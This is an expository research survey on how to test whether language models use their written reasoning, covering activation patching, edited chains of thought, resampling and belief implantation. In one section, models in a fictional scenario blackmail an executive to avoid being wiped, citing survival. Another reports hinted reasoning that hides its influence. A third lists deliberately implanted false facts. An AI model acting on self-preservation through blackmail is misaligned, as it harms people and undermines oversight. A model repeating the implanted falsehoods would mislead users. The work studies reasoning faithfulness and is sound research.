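### Linking stated concepts to features

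The activations at a token mix many kinds of information. In feature-level tests, experimenters try to separate this information with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable concept, such as lateness, so experimenters can insert or remove it without changing the others.

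Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, used this method on two small models. They took feature activations from a run whose prompt included three worked examples and inserted them into a run with only the question. This made the correct answer more likely in the 2.8-billion-parameter model but had no reliable effect in the 70-million-parameter one. The activations came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The test therefore shows that the worked examples affected useful features, but it provides no evidence about claims the model wrote itself.

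Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, did use the model's own reasoning. They recorded the features active at the answer position when a model answered directly, and again when it answered after reasoning. They then removed the features common to both from the direct run and measured the effect on the answer:

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

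Suppose a "late arrival" feature is active both when the model answers "miss" immediately and when it answers "miss" after writing "15:45". If removing this feature lowers the probability of "miss" from 0.9 to 0.4, Δp is 0.5.

Across five models and four datasets, removing the features shared by the two runs had a large effect on the answer, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other active features had almost none. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. A model can therefore use much the same concepts in its reasoning and its direct answer without those concepts strongly influencing the answer.

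The researchers also used another language model to describe what the features represented. For a question about the decline of Chinese folk art, some of the influential features matched ideas in the written reasoning and others did not. One of the shared features seemed to represent translation from Chinese to English, which the reasoning never mentioned. Some ideas in the text also did not appear among the most active features.

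A large Δp does not show that the model used what it wrote, although Wang and colleagues treat it as evidence of faithful reasoning. Their main test removes features from the direct run, which contains no written reasoning. Removing them from the run with reasoning had a similarly large effect, but that could also happen if the written reasoning and the answer had a common source. In the train example, the question could activate "late arrival", which could then influence both the claim and the verdict. To test whether the claim itself influences the verdict, an experimenter would have to change the feature only at the tokens of "15:45" and check whether the verdict changed.

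The choice of layer can also affect the result. In Llama-3.1-8B, Δp differed by as much as 0.3 between adjacent layers, so an experimenter who examined only one layer could reach the wrong conclusion.

### Backup components

A patch may fail because the experimenter chose the wrong layer or position, because the network holds a copy of the information elsewhere, or because another part of the network compensates for the change. McGrath and colleagues studied this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual sentences, such as which sport a player was known for. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. Some later components that normally reduce the leading answer's score also reduced it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

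Suppose a component adds 10 points to the score for "miss". Removing it has a direct effect of −10, but later components make up 7 points, so the score falls by only 3. If they made up all 10, the total effect would be 0, even though the component normally supplies those points.

Experimenters can address this by measuring the direct effect as well as the total effect. They isolate the direct effect by holding later components at their original values during the patch. Letting those components change and recording their responses will show which ones compensate. Experimenters can then patch the suspected backups together with the original component. In the arrival time example, this could mean patching both the claim and any positions where the network recalculates the time.

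Mueller describes a related problem. Even if A causes B and B causes C, A may not cause C. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In the train example, moving the departure from 14:10 to 14:15 changes the arrival time to 15:50. The arrival time can affect the verdict, but the traveller misses the connection either way. An experimenter who looked only at the verdict would not detect the link between the departure and the claim.

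Mueller recommends including some of these local links and using more varied examples. In a small model that continues numbered lists, he measured the effect on an internal feature for "next item in a sequence" instead of on the final output. He saw that earlier features for individual numbers and number lists combined to produce this feature, an interaction that had not been found in the original analysis. For the train, an experimenter could measure how the departure time affects the activations at the claim and, separately, how those activations affect the verdict.

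### Dormant pathways

Patching can also create a cause that was not there before. The risk arises when researchers patch only a subspace, meaning some directions in the activations and not the rest. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has three internal numbers. Given an input x, it sets them to (x, 0, x) and computes

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output always equals x, and only the third number passes x to the output. The first number changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is called dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0.

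Now take one run with x = 1 and another with x = 5. The internal numbers are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Suppose the experimenter patches the second run into the first along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The calculation adds half of the difference between 5 and 1 to each, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output is

0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The output is now 5 because the difference in the unused first number has activated the dormant second one. This makes it look as if the patch has located where the network stores x, even though the third number, which carries the input, is still 1.

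Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an old model. The model completed sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". They searched for a direction that would make the model favour "John" when patched, once in a feed-forward layer, which works on one token at a time, and once in the residual stream, the running total that all layers add to. In the table, 0% means the patch left the preference for "Mary" unchanged, and 100% means it removed it completely.

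| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, removing the disconnected part, which later components cannot read, eliminated most of the effect. Replacing all of the layer's activations even strengthened the preference for "Mary" slightly. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. A search could also find an effective direction when the feed-forward layer's weights were random, so finding one is poor evidence on its own that a layer stores the information.

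To guard against these illusions, an experimenter should use the same checks: remove the disconnected part and repeat the patch, compare it with a patch of the whole component, and patch the residual stream where possible. Chen and colleagues cite a reply by Wu and others, who dispute that these cases are illusions. They argue that such effects are a normal result of networks spreading information over many directions, and that patching can still reveal real structure.

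### Unnatural activations

In the three-number network, the patch made the second number 2, although it is always 0 on real inputs. Patches on language models can also create states that no ordinary input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three common methods: adding an average difference between two conditions, editing the features of a sparse autoencoder, and searching for a subspace as Makelov and colleagues did. It measured how far the edited activations were from natural ones and compared this with the distance between two natural samples. The edited activations were farther away with all three methods, even when the edits changed the model's behaviour as intended.

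An experimenter can reduce the problem by inserting whole activations from a real run, and can detect it by comparing the patched activations with natural ones. But even a whole activation can be unnatural in its new setting. If the experimenter inserts the activation for "15:30" at layer 20, lower layers at the same tokens still hold "15:45", a combination that ordinary text would never produce. Inserting random vectors of the same length can show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone, as it did for a fifth of the successful patches in the study by Mehrafarin and colleagues.

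An experimenter can't tell whether a result is false from the overall distance between the altered activations and natural ones. In the three-number network, changing the first number to 100 would create a very unnatural state but leave the output the same, while a small change to the second number would change the output. The experimenter therefore needs to check whether the activations stay within their normal range along the directions that later layers use.

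## Does the model notice an edited claim and reason differently because of it?

Edited text can put a model in an unnatural state, just as patched activations can. A model that normally uses its claim may go back to the question only because the edit made the claim conflict with it. If this happens in the train example, an experimenter who changes 15:45 to 15:30 will see the verdict stay at "miss" and wrongly conclude that the model normally does not use its claim.

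A language model has no record of who wrote each word. If the preceding text is the same, a "15:30" that an experimenter inserts produces the same activations as one that the model samples. The model can respond only to how unlikely the time was and whether it contradicts other text. Here, "noticing" an edit means that the unlikeliness or contradiction changes the model's later computation, whether or not the model mentions it.

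Gao (2023), in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, found early signs that a model can notice an edited claim and reason differently because of it. He changed one randomly chosen number in GPT-4's written working on grade-school word problems by at most 3, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. GPT-4, now a very old model, still reached the right answer on 68% of the problems it had originally got right. The rate was 65% even for problems it could solve only with written reasoning. Gao suggested that the model might be correcting the number like a typo, or doing computation that the text doesn't show. He also warned that a model may use the value that most copies of a number share, so that changing one copy has little effect.

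### Sums with one altered number

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, studied the problem in detail. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, additions of two three-digit numbers, and put the working for 256 problems into one fixed format. For 214 + 352, the main part would be

214 + 300 = 514, 514 + 50 = 564, 564 + 2 = 566

In the first experiment, the researchers changed one number and recorded only the next number the model produced. For example, if the second 514 becomes 614, the altered step implies 664. Averaged over five kinds of step, the model produced the implied number 39.3% of the time. Even for the kind that only required copying the result of the last addition into the sentence that states the sum, the model copied the altered result only about half the time and otherwise wrote the original one.

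The number 514 appears twice in the working, first as a result and then as the start of the next addition. This repetition complicates the reading of these rates, which seem to show that the model used its written steps less than half the time. In an appendix to the paper, the researchers report what happened to the next sum when they changed either copy or both.

| Altered text | Next sum matches the altered number |
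|---|---|
| First copy only | 9.4% |
| Second copy only | 21.1% |
| Second copy and the addition before the first copy | 52.7% |
| Both copies | 100% |

When the researchers changed both copies, the working contained the false statement 214 + 300 = 614, while the question still implied the original sum. The model continued from 614 every time, so it does not reject every false claim. It seems to stop relying on a number when the two copies disagree. The model usually used the original value whichever copy the researchers changed, so something else, probably the numbers in the question, must have determined which one it used. Similarly, changing only the last copy of the sum never altered the final answer the model gave the user, but changing the last two copies altered it 99.2% of the time.

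If a model states a claim more than once and an experimenter edits only one mention, the experiment may be testing how the model resolves a contradiction. For example, if the model has written "15:45" twice before its verdict, the experimenter needs to change both.

### What the model writes after an edit

In the second experiment, Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after the altered number. Two people sorted 60 continuations into four kinds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then sorted all 3,072.

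| Continuation | What the model does | Human labels | Claude's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Points out the error and recalculates | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through | Carries the error into a wrong final answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery | Adds an unnecessary step that leads back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | Reasons with the error, then gives the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

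In one recovery, the problem was 252 + 175 and the altered working began by adding 500. The model then subtracted 325, which corrected the total. That step is hard to explain unless the model was already using the right answer or the original 175. Kang and colleagues treat recovery and override as signs that the model was justifying an answer it had reached in some other way.

Corrections are harder to interpret. The model may have checked 214 + 300 and found it isn't 614, or it may have compared the altered working with an answer it had already computed. An earlier paper, *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), found evidence that faithful and unfaithful recoveries from errors come from distinct mechanisms, so a single recovery rate may combine the two. The human labels cover only five additions, each altered at 12 positions, so Claude's larger count is the better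 guide to how common each kind is.

By either count, the model's most common response to an altered number was to object to it. Objecting shows how the model handles an error, but gives little evidence of how it would have used the original number.

### Where the response begins

In the next two experiments, Kang and colleagues examined the network's internal processing during the second addition, 514 + 50 in the example. They patched the activations at the altered number, one layer at a time, using activations from a run on a different problem where that number was correct. Patches in layers 5 to 19 worked best at producing the implied sum. Patches in earlier or later layers mostly left the original sum unchanged.

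Late patches fail because the information has already moved to later tokens. Early patches may fail because the layers above them can still respond to the contradiction. Kang and colleagues infer that the network marks the number as suspect at around layer 5, and that a patch above this point overwrites the mark. They also patched every layer up to a given one, instead of one layer alone. If the error were detected at later tokens, from the altered number's activations in the lowest layers, the rate should have stayed low throughout. The pattern was much the same as before, which suggests that the mark is in the altered number's own activations.

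Another possible explanation is that the patched activations may already have contained the next sum as well as "614", because they came from a problem with a different second number, such as 214 + 452. An experimenter could check this by taking the activations from a run on the original question in which both copies read 614. This removes the difference in question without introducing a disagreement between the copies.

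The fourth experiment tested the role of attention. Kang and colleagues saved the attention weights from 20 other additions, once with unedited working and once with an altered number. They then made the network use these weights as it processed the 256 edited problems.

| Attention weights | Next sum matches the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to respond to the edit | 21.1% |
| Fixed to those from edited runs | 14.7% |
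| Fixed to those from unedited runs | 73.3% |

A simplified example shows why this could happen. Suppose the network normally puts a weight of 0.8 on the second 514 and 0.2 on the first. When the second is changed to 614, the weights shift to 0.3 on the second and 0.7 on the first, so most of the information comes from the unaltered copy. Fixing the weights at 0.8 and 0.2 prevents this shift. The control, in the middle row of the table, indicates that fixing the weights doesn't raise the rate by itself.

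### Restoring normal reliance or forcing it?

With the attention weights fixed, the altered number reaches later steps by the usual path, so the 73.3% could estimate how much the model relies on the number when nobody edits it. But attention normally depends on the text, and a model might compare the two copies of the number and use it only if they agree. Fixing the weights would disable that check, so the experimenter would see reliance where the model would normally not use the number.

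When the researchers altered two copies of the number without restricting the model's attention, the model followed the altered number every time, which favours the first interpretation for this step. Two very different tests therefore support the conclusion that the second addition normally uses the written number, at least when its copies match.

Freezing attention worked less well elsewhere. When the model only had to copy the last result, both sets of frozen weights made it follow the altered number less often than it did when attention was not frozen. Kang and colleagues suspect that frozen weights generally damage the computation because weights from one problem are applied to the content of another. During the first addition, weights from edited runs made the model produce seemingly random numbers close to the original or implied sum.

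They also tried to remove the suspected mark directly by subtracting a direction associated with backtracking, which they call "doubt", from the activations at layer 12. This raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, while random directions of similar size had no meaningful effect. However, the average difference between edited and unedited activations barely pointed along the doubt direction. The direction evidently affects how much the model relies on a number, but it may not be how the network registers an edit.

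The evidence comes mainly from one model, one kind of sum and one fixed wording. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed altered steps considerably more often than that model did. With different instructions, GPT-OSS-20B followed some steps almost always and others almost never. Three-digit sums are also easy to recompute. Kang and colleagues expect similar side effects on harder problems because each step remains easy, but they did not test this.

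### Noticing without saying so

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked four large open reasoning models whether their reasoning had been changed. Half of the chains had been altered, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models did only modestly better than guessing when warned that their reasoning might have changed, and no better without a warning. They were about as good at detecting changes in other models' chains as in their own. When told that a chain had changed, they found an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but almost never found a paraphrased or missing one.

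Reasoning models are much better at finding mistakes. When von Recum and colleagues asked models to locate the first error in a chain of reasoning, gpt-oss-120b succeeded 90.7% of the time on multistep arithmetic, compared with 44.0% for the much older GPT-4. So a model can recognize that "15:30" is wrong without suspecting that someone inserted it. Recognizing the mistake is enough to interfere with a test of whether the model uses its claim.

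A model may also respond to an edit without mentioning any problem. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" in the answers of 19 open models with an unrelated word as the models wrote them, then measured surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token it wrote. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of about 0.69. For all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a replacement was higher than in unaltered answers. GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the addition experiments, had the largest rise, 0.54, but remarked on the odd word in only 13% of its replies. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been replaced.

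The rise in surprisal is weak evidence of detection, since text that follows a nonsense word is harder to predict anyway. Most replies also became incoherent or kept returning to the odd word. G. and Lindsey (2026) provide better evidence in *From Simulation to Enaction*, which uses more natural text. They measured entropy, the average surprisal over all possible next tokens, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and about 0.69 when two tokens each have half. Each of five models had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading the other models' answers.

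In Llama-3.1-70B, G. and Lindsey found activations that tracked how surprising the latest token was. Steering towards higher surprise made the model's next predictions less certain. But when they asked the model whether someone else had written the start of its answer, changing only the surprise-related activations did not change its verdict, which depended on other activations. A model's report that nothing is wrong is therefore poor evidence that an edit had no side effects.

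*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation between identifying inserted text and resisting it. The experimenters chose questions on which Claude Opus 4.5 had a stable preference, such as indie games over blockbusters, and inserted reasoning in favour of the other option. The model resisted, moving away from the inserted position, in 48.6% of cases, but identified the text as foreign in only about 35%. In a quarter of cases it resisted without identifying the insertion. An unfamiliar style mainly affected identification, while disagreement with the model's preference mainly affected resistance. Rewriting an edit in the model's own style may therefore hide the edit without making the model more likely to reason from it.

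### Replacing a sentence with one the model might have written

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the model's own alternatives to a sentence instead of writing replacements. In this method, called resampling, the researchers return to the point just before the sentence and let the model continue many times from there. They then compare the outcomes of continuations that express the same idea as the original sentence with the outcomes of those that don't. A replacement is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it after the preceding text, and off-policy otherwise. Most sentences that are handwritten or taken from another context are off-policy.

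Their main case is a fictional scenario in which a model acts as a company's AI assistant. Its emails reveal that an executive will wipe it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. The researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, and sampled 100 continuations for every sentence. They first measured a sentence S by

importance(S) = D_KL[p(outcome | S replaced by a different idea) ‖ p(outcome | S kept)]

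D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all outcomes, with p from the first set and q from the second. If the model blackmails in 60% of runs with the sentence and 50% without it, and there are only two outcomes, the importance is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020

A second model converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A replacement sentence counts as a different idea if its similarity to the original is below the median.

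### Ideas that return

Removing a sentence may achieve little if the model expresses the same idea later. In the train example, a model that skips the arrival time might still write "so it gets in at 15:45" just before its verdict. Macar and colleagues therefore resample the sentence, look for the closest match in the new text, and resample again from there if the match is too similar. The number of rounds before the idea stays away is the sentence's resilience. They then calculate a second score, which they call counterfactual++ importance:

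importance++(S) = D_KL[p(outcome | no idea like S from that point on) ‖ p(outcome | S kept)]

Stated self-preservation motives, such as "My primary goal is survival", had little effect by this measure. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their importance scores were only about 0.001 to 0.003. In the two-outcome example, a score of 0.002 would mean that blackmail fell from 60% to about 57%. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher.

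Macar and colleagues conclude that the stated motives work more like rationalizations than causes. That is a reasonable conclusion about the written sentences, but the prompt also announces the wipe and tells the model to consider what its situation means for its goals. The prompt could therefore give the model a motive that directly affects its decision, whether or not the model writes that motive down. The researchers acknowledge that their null result doesn't settle whether self-preservation influences the models internally.

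The second score can also be above zero when a sentence has no effect, because it selects runs by what happens after the sentence. Suppose 50 of 100 runs end in blackmail with or without a survival sentence. The idea of survival returns later in 40 of the blackmail runs and 10 of the others, because plans for blackmail tend to mention survival. Of the 50 runs in which it never returns, 10 end in blackmail. The blackmail rate therefore appears to fall from 50% to 20%, and the score is about 0.19.

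This bias tends to exaggerate effects, so it probably doesn't explain the tiny scores for stated motives. It may explain part of the high scores for planning sentences, since a run that never again mentions a blackmail plan will rarely end in blackmail. Resampling only from the point where the idea returns reduces the bias, because a run already heading towards blackmail keeps its earlier text. But the experimenter must also count the runs in which the idea keeps returning, since dropping them would reintroduce the bias.

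### On-policy and off-policy replacements compared

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that might discourage harmful behaviour, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, off-policy sentences usually had little effect on the final outcome. Resampled sentences had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The next table shows the immediate effect of each kind of sentence on the text around it, and results from mathematics problems. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

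| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored resampled sentences least often, but in mathematics they ignored them most often, and handwritten sentences changed the plan more frequently. Off-policy edits therefore do not always understate a claim's influence. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on their context.

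The replacements also differed in content. One handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." One resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative", which the model wrote after a far-fetched idea about who might have the executive's passcode. In the resampled sentence, the model identifies a flaw in a specific plan, so that sentence could have more influence even if both were equally natural. A fairer comparison would keep the claim the same and vary only how likely the model was to write the sentence.

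This is easier with an arrival time than with an expression of doubt. An experimenter could sample many responses, see which wrong times the model sometimes writes after "it arrives at", and use those in the edit. But if the model writes 15:45 in 9,999 of 10,000 responses, the experimenter will have almost no alternatives. Resampling therefore works best for claims that vary between responses, and helps least with simple facts that the model nearly always gets right.

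The same paper also measures the effect of sentences without replacing any of them. Qwen3-8B read résumés for an IT job and decided whether to interview each candidate. The researchers compared the probability of "yes" just before and just after each sentence the model wrote, then averaged over similar sentences. For one résumé, sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the probability of "yes" by 7.5 percentage points. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already settled the decision. This method avoids unnatural text but covers only claims that the model happens to make.

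### Transplanting hinted reasoning

Researchers can also move a model's own text from one prompt to another. Macar and colleagues selected 40 exam questions on which a hint giving a professor's supposed opinion made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question and gave the model the first sentence of that chain, then the first two, and so on. They sampled 100 continuations each time.

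Macar and colleagues removed the hint from the prompt and gave the model part of a chain of thought that had been written with it. As they supplied more of the chain, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, and the model did not immediately reject this reasoning. The hint also made the word "Wait" 30% less common in the original chains. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which a hint biases many small choices throughout the chain.

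The gradual rise shows that the text could lead the model towards the hinted answer without the hint. The rise is weaker evidence that the hint had biased every part of the text, because the researchers chose chains that ended in that answer. Any argument for option B may make B more likely as the argument goes on. Transplanting chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful control.

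### Telling an unused claim from a distrusted one

In the train example, all the altered times should imply that the traveller catches the connection, so that the results help separate a claim the model normally ignores from one it drops because of the edit.

| Test | If the model normally ignores the claim | If it drops the claim only when altered |
|---|---|---|
| Change one of two mentions of the time | Verdict stays at "miss" | Verdict stays at "miss" |
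| Change both mentions | Verdict stays at "miss" | Verdict changes to "catch" |
| Try altered times that the model is more likely to write | Verdict stays at "miss" | Verdict changes more often as the time becomes more likely |
| Fix attention to its pattern from unedited runs | Verdict stays at "miss" | Verdict changes to "catch" |
| Fix attention to its pattern from edited runs | Verdict stays at "miss" | Verdict stays at "miss" |

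Results will often fall between the two columns. In the addition experiments, the network often gave substantial probability to both the original number and the implied one, so both routes were active at once.

The results for the second addition fit the right-hand column, so the rate after changing one copy would alone have badly understated how much the model relied on its working. The same tests could help explain why Qwen3-235B usually failed to follow edited code traces in the study by Somov and colleagues. If the model still ignored a trace in which every affected line had been changed consistently, it would be much more likely that it was recalculating from the code than that it distrusted a single odd value.

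## Does a claim the model accepts shape its inferences in other contexts?

A model can use an altered claim in its next step but not in later ones. Suppose a train's arrival time is changed from 15:45 to 15:30, and the model accepts the change and concludes that the traveller will catch the 15:40 connection. If a friend then asks when the train gets in and the model answers 15:45, the altered claim has affected the first conclusion but not the second, though both depend on it.

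A claim can also guide a model's inferences after the sentence stating it is gone, but only if the model's weights, the numbers set by training, hold the claim. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the text and activations don't carry over. The model therefore can't use one traveller's arrival time in a new conversation unless other software has saved it. It can still use general claims, such as that a cake should bake at a certain temperature. An experimenter can test a general claim by asking new questions that never mention it, but testing a one-off claim requires leaving the sentence in the text and changing what the model must combine it with.

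### Inferential promiscuity

In 1978, the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that beliefs are inferentially promiscuous, meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable additional beliefs. He contrasted beliefs with information that the mind uses only for a narrow purpose, such as the rules behind a speaker's sense of grammar. Suppose a linguist thinks a colleague's theory is wrong if English follows a certain rule. If she comes to believe that English follows the rule, she will conclude the theory is wrong. But her brain may have applied the same rule since childhood without leading her to that conclusion.

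A test for promiscuity should therefore supply new premises and check whether the model combines them correctly with the claim. In the train example, the experimenter could write one of two arrival times into the model's reasoning and then add a new fact.

| New premise | Conclusion from 15:45 | Conclusion from 15:30 |
|---|---|---|
| A museum 20 minutes' walk away stops admitting visitors at 16:00 | too late (16:05) | in time (15:50) |
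| A friend can wait at the station until 15:40 | misses the friend | meets the friend |
| The museum is 40 minutes' walk away | too late (16:25) | too late (16:10) |
| The ticket costs £20 and the traveller pays with a £50 note | £30 change | £30 change |

The last two rows are controls. A model that simply associates 15:30 with being on time would pass the first two rows but fail the third. A model disrupted by the edit might also get the change wrong.

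### Do standards of belief apply to language models?

Some philosophers object to testing language models against a standard for beliefs. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a bare model only predicts which words are likely to come next, and that a simple question-answering system built on one does not, properly speaking, have beliefs, because it cannot check its words against an external reality. He accepts "believes" as convenient shorthand and does not rule out that the word could properly apply to some future system. His argument applies less clearly to current agents, which can search the web and run code, than to the chatbots of 2022.

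Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish irrational systems, which break the norms of rationality, from arational ones, to which the norms do not apply. Their distinction separates a person with contradictory beliefs from a toaster. They argue that a false belief is defective, but that there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text succeed when they help it do so, whether or not they are true, so on their view such a model has no beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give these states a new standard of correctness, and they can then become beliefs.

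The museum test measures only whether changing the claim changes the conclusion, so it does not depend on who is right. The dispute does affect how to describe a failure. If the norms do not apply, a model that uses 15:30 for the connection and 15:45 for the friend has not made an error of rationality, but the inconsistency still matters to anyone who relies on its answers.

### Early consistency tests

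In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase et al. (2021) took the practical view that a belief is whatever helps to predict behaviour, and turned some of the philosophical criteria for belief into measurements. One criterion, from the philosophers Newen and Starzak, is that a belief should be able to combine with other information, which is close to Stich's criterion.

The researchers changed a model's weights to alter its answer to one statement, then checked its answers to others. If the model now accepts "A viper is a vertebrate", it should also accept the paraphrase "Vipers are vertebrates" and the consequence "A viper has a brain". Its answer to "A viper is venomous" should stay the same, because being a vertebrate does not determine whether an animal is venomous. This last test detects edits that change everything the model says about vipers.

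Even before any edits, the models gave consistent answers to paraphrases less than 70% of the time, and their consistency with logical consequences was mixed. Hase and colleagues also drew graphs in which an arrow from one belief to another means that changing the first changes the second, and many of the arrows made no sense. The models had only about 100 million parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but later studies use much the same tests.

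### Three ways to implant a fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested more distant inferences in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, and measured how far each behaved like something the model had learned in its original training. For each fact, they first wrote a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it was true. They then compared three methods:

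- **Prompting:** Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **Direct editing:** They split the description into short claims such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking is 350°F" and changed the final item to 450°F. A method called AlphaEdit then altered the weights of one layer so that the internal pattern for the subject led to the new item. It restricted the change to directions that should leave other stored facts alone.
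- **Synthetic documents:** Another model wrote 40,000 documents that took the fact for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers trained Llama on these, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents came to about 20 million tokens per fact.

The web pages were meant to stop the model from mentioning the fact in unrelated conversations. For the same reason, each synthetic document began with a short marker that the model saw but did not learn to produce.

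The facts varied in plausibility. Nine were egregious, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance, and five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete sealing its own cracks with methane from the air. Another five were false accounts of events from before the model's training data ended, and five concerned events after that date. The table summarizes the results for facts that were not egregious.

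| Method | Used in distant inferences | Survived challenge | Looked true to a standard probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | usually | often not | usually |
| Direct editing | rarely | rarely | less often |
| Synthetic documents | usually | usually | usually |

Direct editing often changed one aspect of a fact without producing a coherent set of consequences. Short claims such as "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" lost their connection to the rest of the story, while longer claims made the edit less precise. AlphaEdit therefore failed partly because the complicated story did not translate well into many small substitutions.

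### Use in distant inferences

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model used the fact in practical tasks, questions about its direct consequences, and Fermi estimates (rough calculations built from several assumptions). For one estimate, they asked for a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The question does not mention baking temperature, but hotter ovens may wear out sooner, so a model that accepts 450°F as the baking temperature should budget for more repairs.

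A language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous responses from the score. If six of ten responses were ambiguous, three fitted the false fact and one fitted the true one, the score would be 75%, even though only three of the ten clearly used the false fact. The scores therefore do not measure how often the tested model uses the false fact in its reasoning.

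A response can also mention a fact without using it in the calculation. One implanted false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. Asked about tuition revenue from courses that combine psychology and finance, the model trained on documents cited this claim as a reason for growing demand. It then multiplied 14 programmes by 68 students and a fee of $64,350, none of which it derived from the claim. A stronger test would ask for a quantity that the implanted fact should change by a known amount, then check whether the model's estimate changes by that amount.

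### Resistance to challenge

Prompting and training on documents gave similar results until the researchers challenged the model. One false claim was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022, when they had rejected it. The researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it really believed. The prompted model answered that the amendment had failed. The model trained on documents repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%, and defended that result through a debate of several turns with another model.

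The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and made it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the false fact and the true one in at most 10% of cases. This is consistent with an early claim shaping the reasoning after it, but the model would be just as stable if the claim and the later reasoning both came from the same source in its weights.

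The main failure was with egregious facts. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but rejected it when asked to find the error in a passage that stated it, so the law fell short of full promiscuity. It is hard to say whether such a model believes the law. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* describes language models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs, which fits this case well.

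The researchers measured plausibility by how much probability the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. Plausibility explained about 60% of the variation in success between facts on most of their measures.

Resistance to challenge is also an imperfect sign of belief, since a good reasoner changes its mind when the evidence is strong enough. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the trained models often accepted it. But the untrained model was about as likely to accept a false account from the same search, except on some kinds of fact. A model that accepts a correction from an authoritative source may therefore still have believed the implanted claim beforehand.

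### Similarity to genuine knowledge

Slocum and colleagues next trained probes on ordinary facts to separate true statements from false ones, then applied the probes to the implanted facts. An implanted fact passed if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Facts given in the prompt or learned from documents usually passed, except for the most egregiously false ones.

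The probe classified facts supplied in the prompt as true, yet the model often gave them up when told to scrutinize its beliefs. The probe may therefore have been detecting what the current text presents as true rather than what the model would conclude without that text.

A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together. The researchers added 20 ordinary topics and trained a probe on 59 of the 60, each time testing it on the one left out. The probe could use any signal that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. It identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

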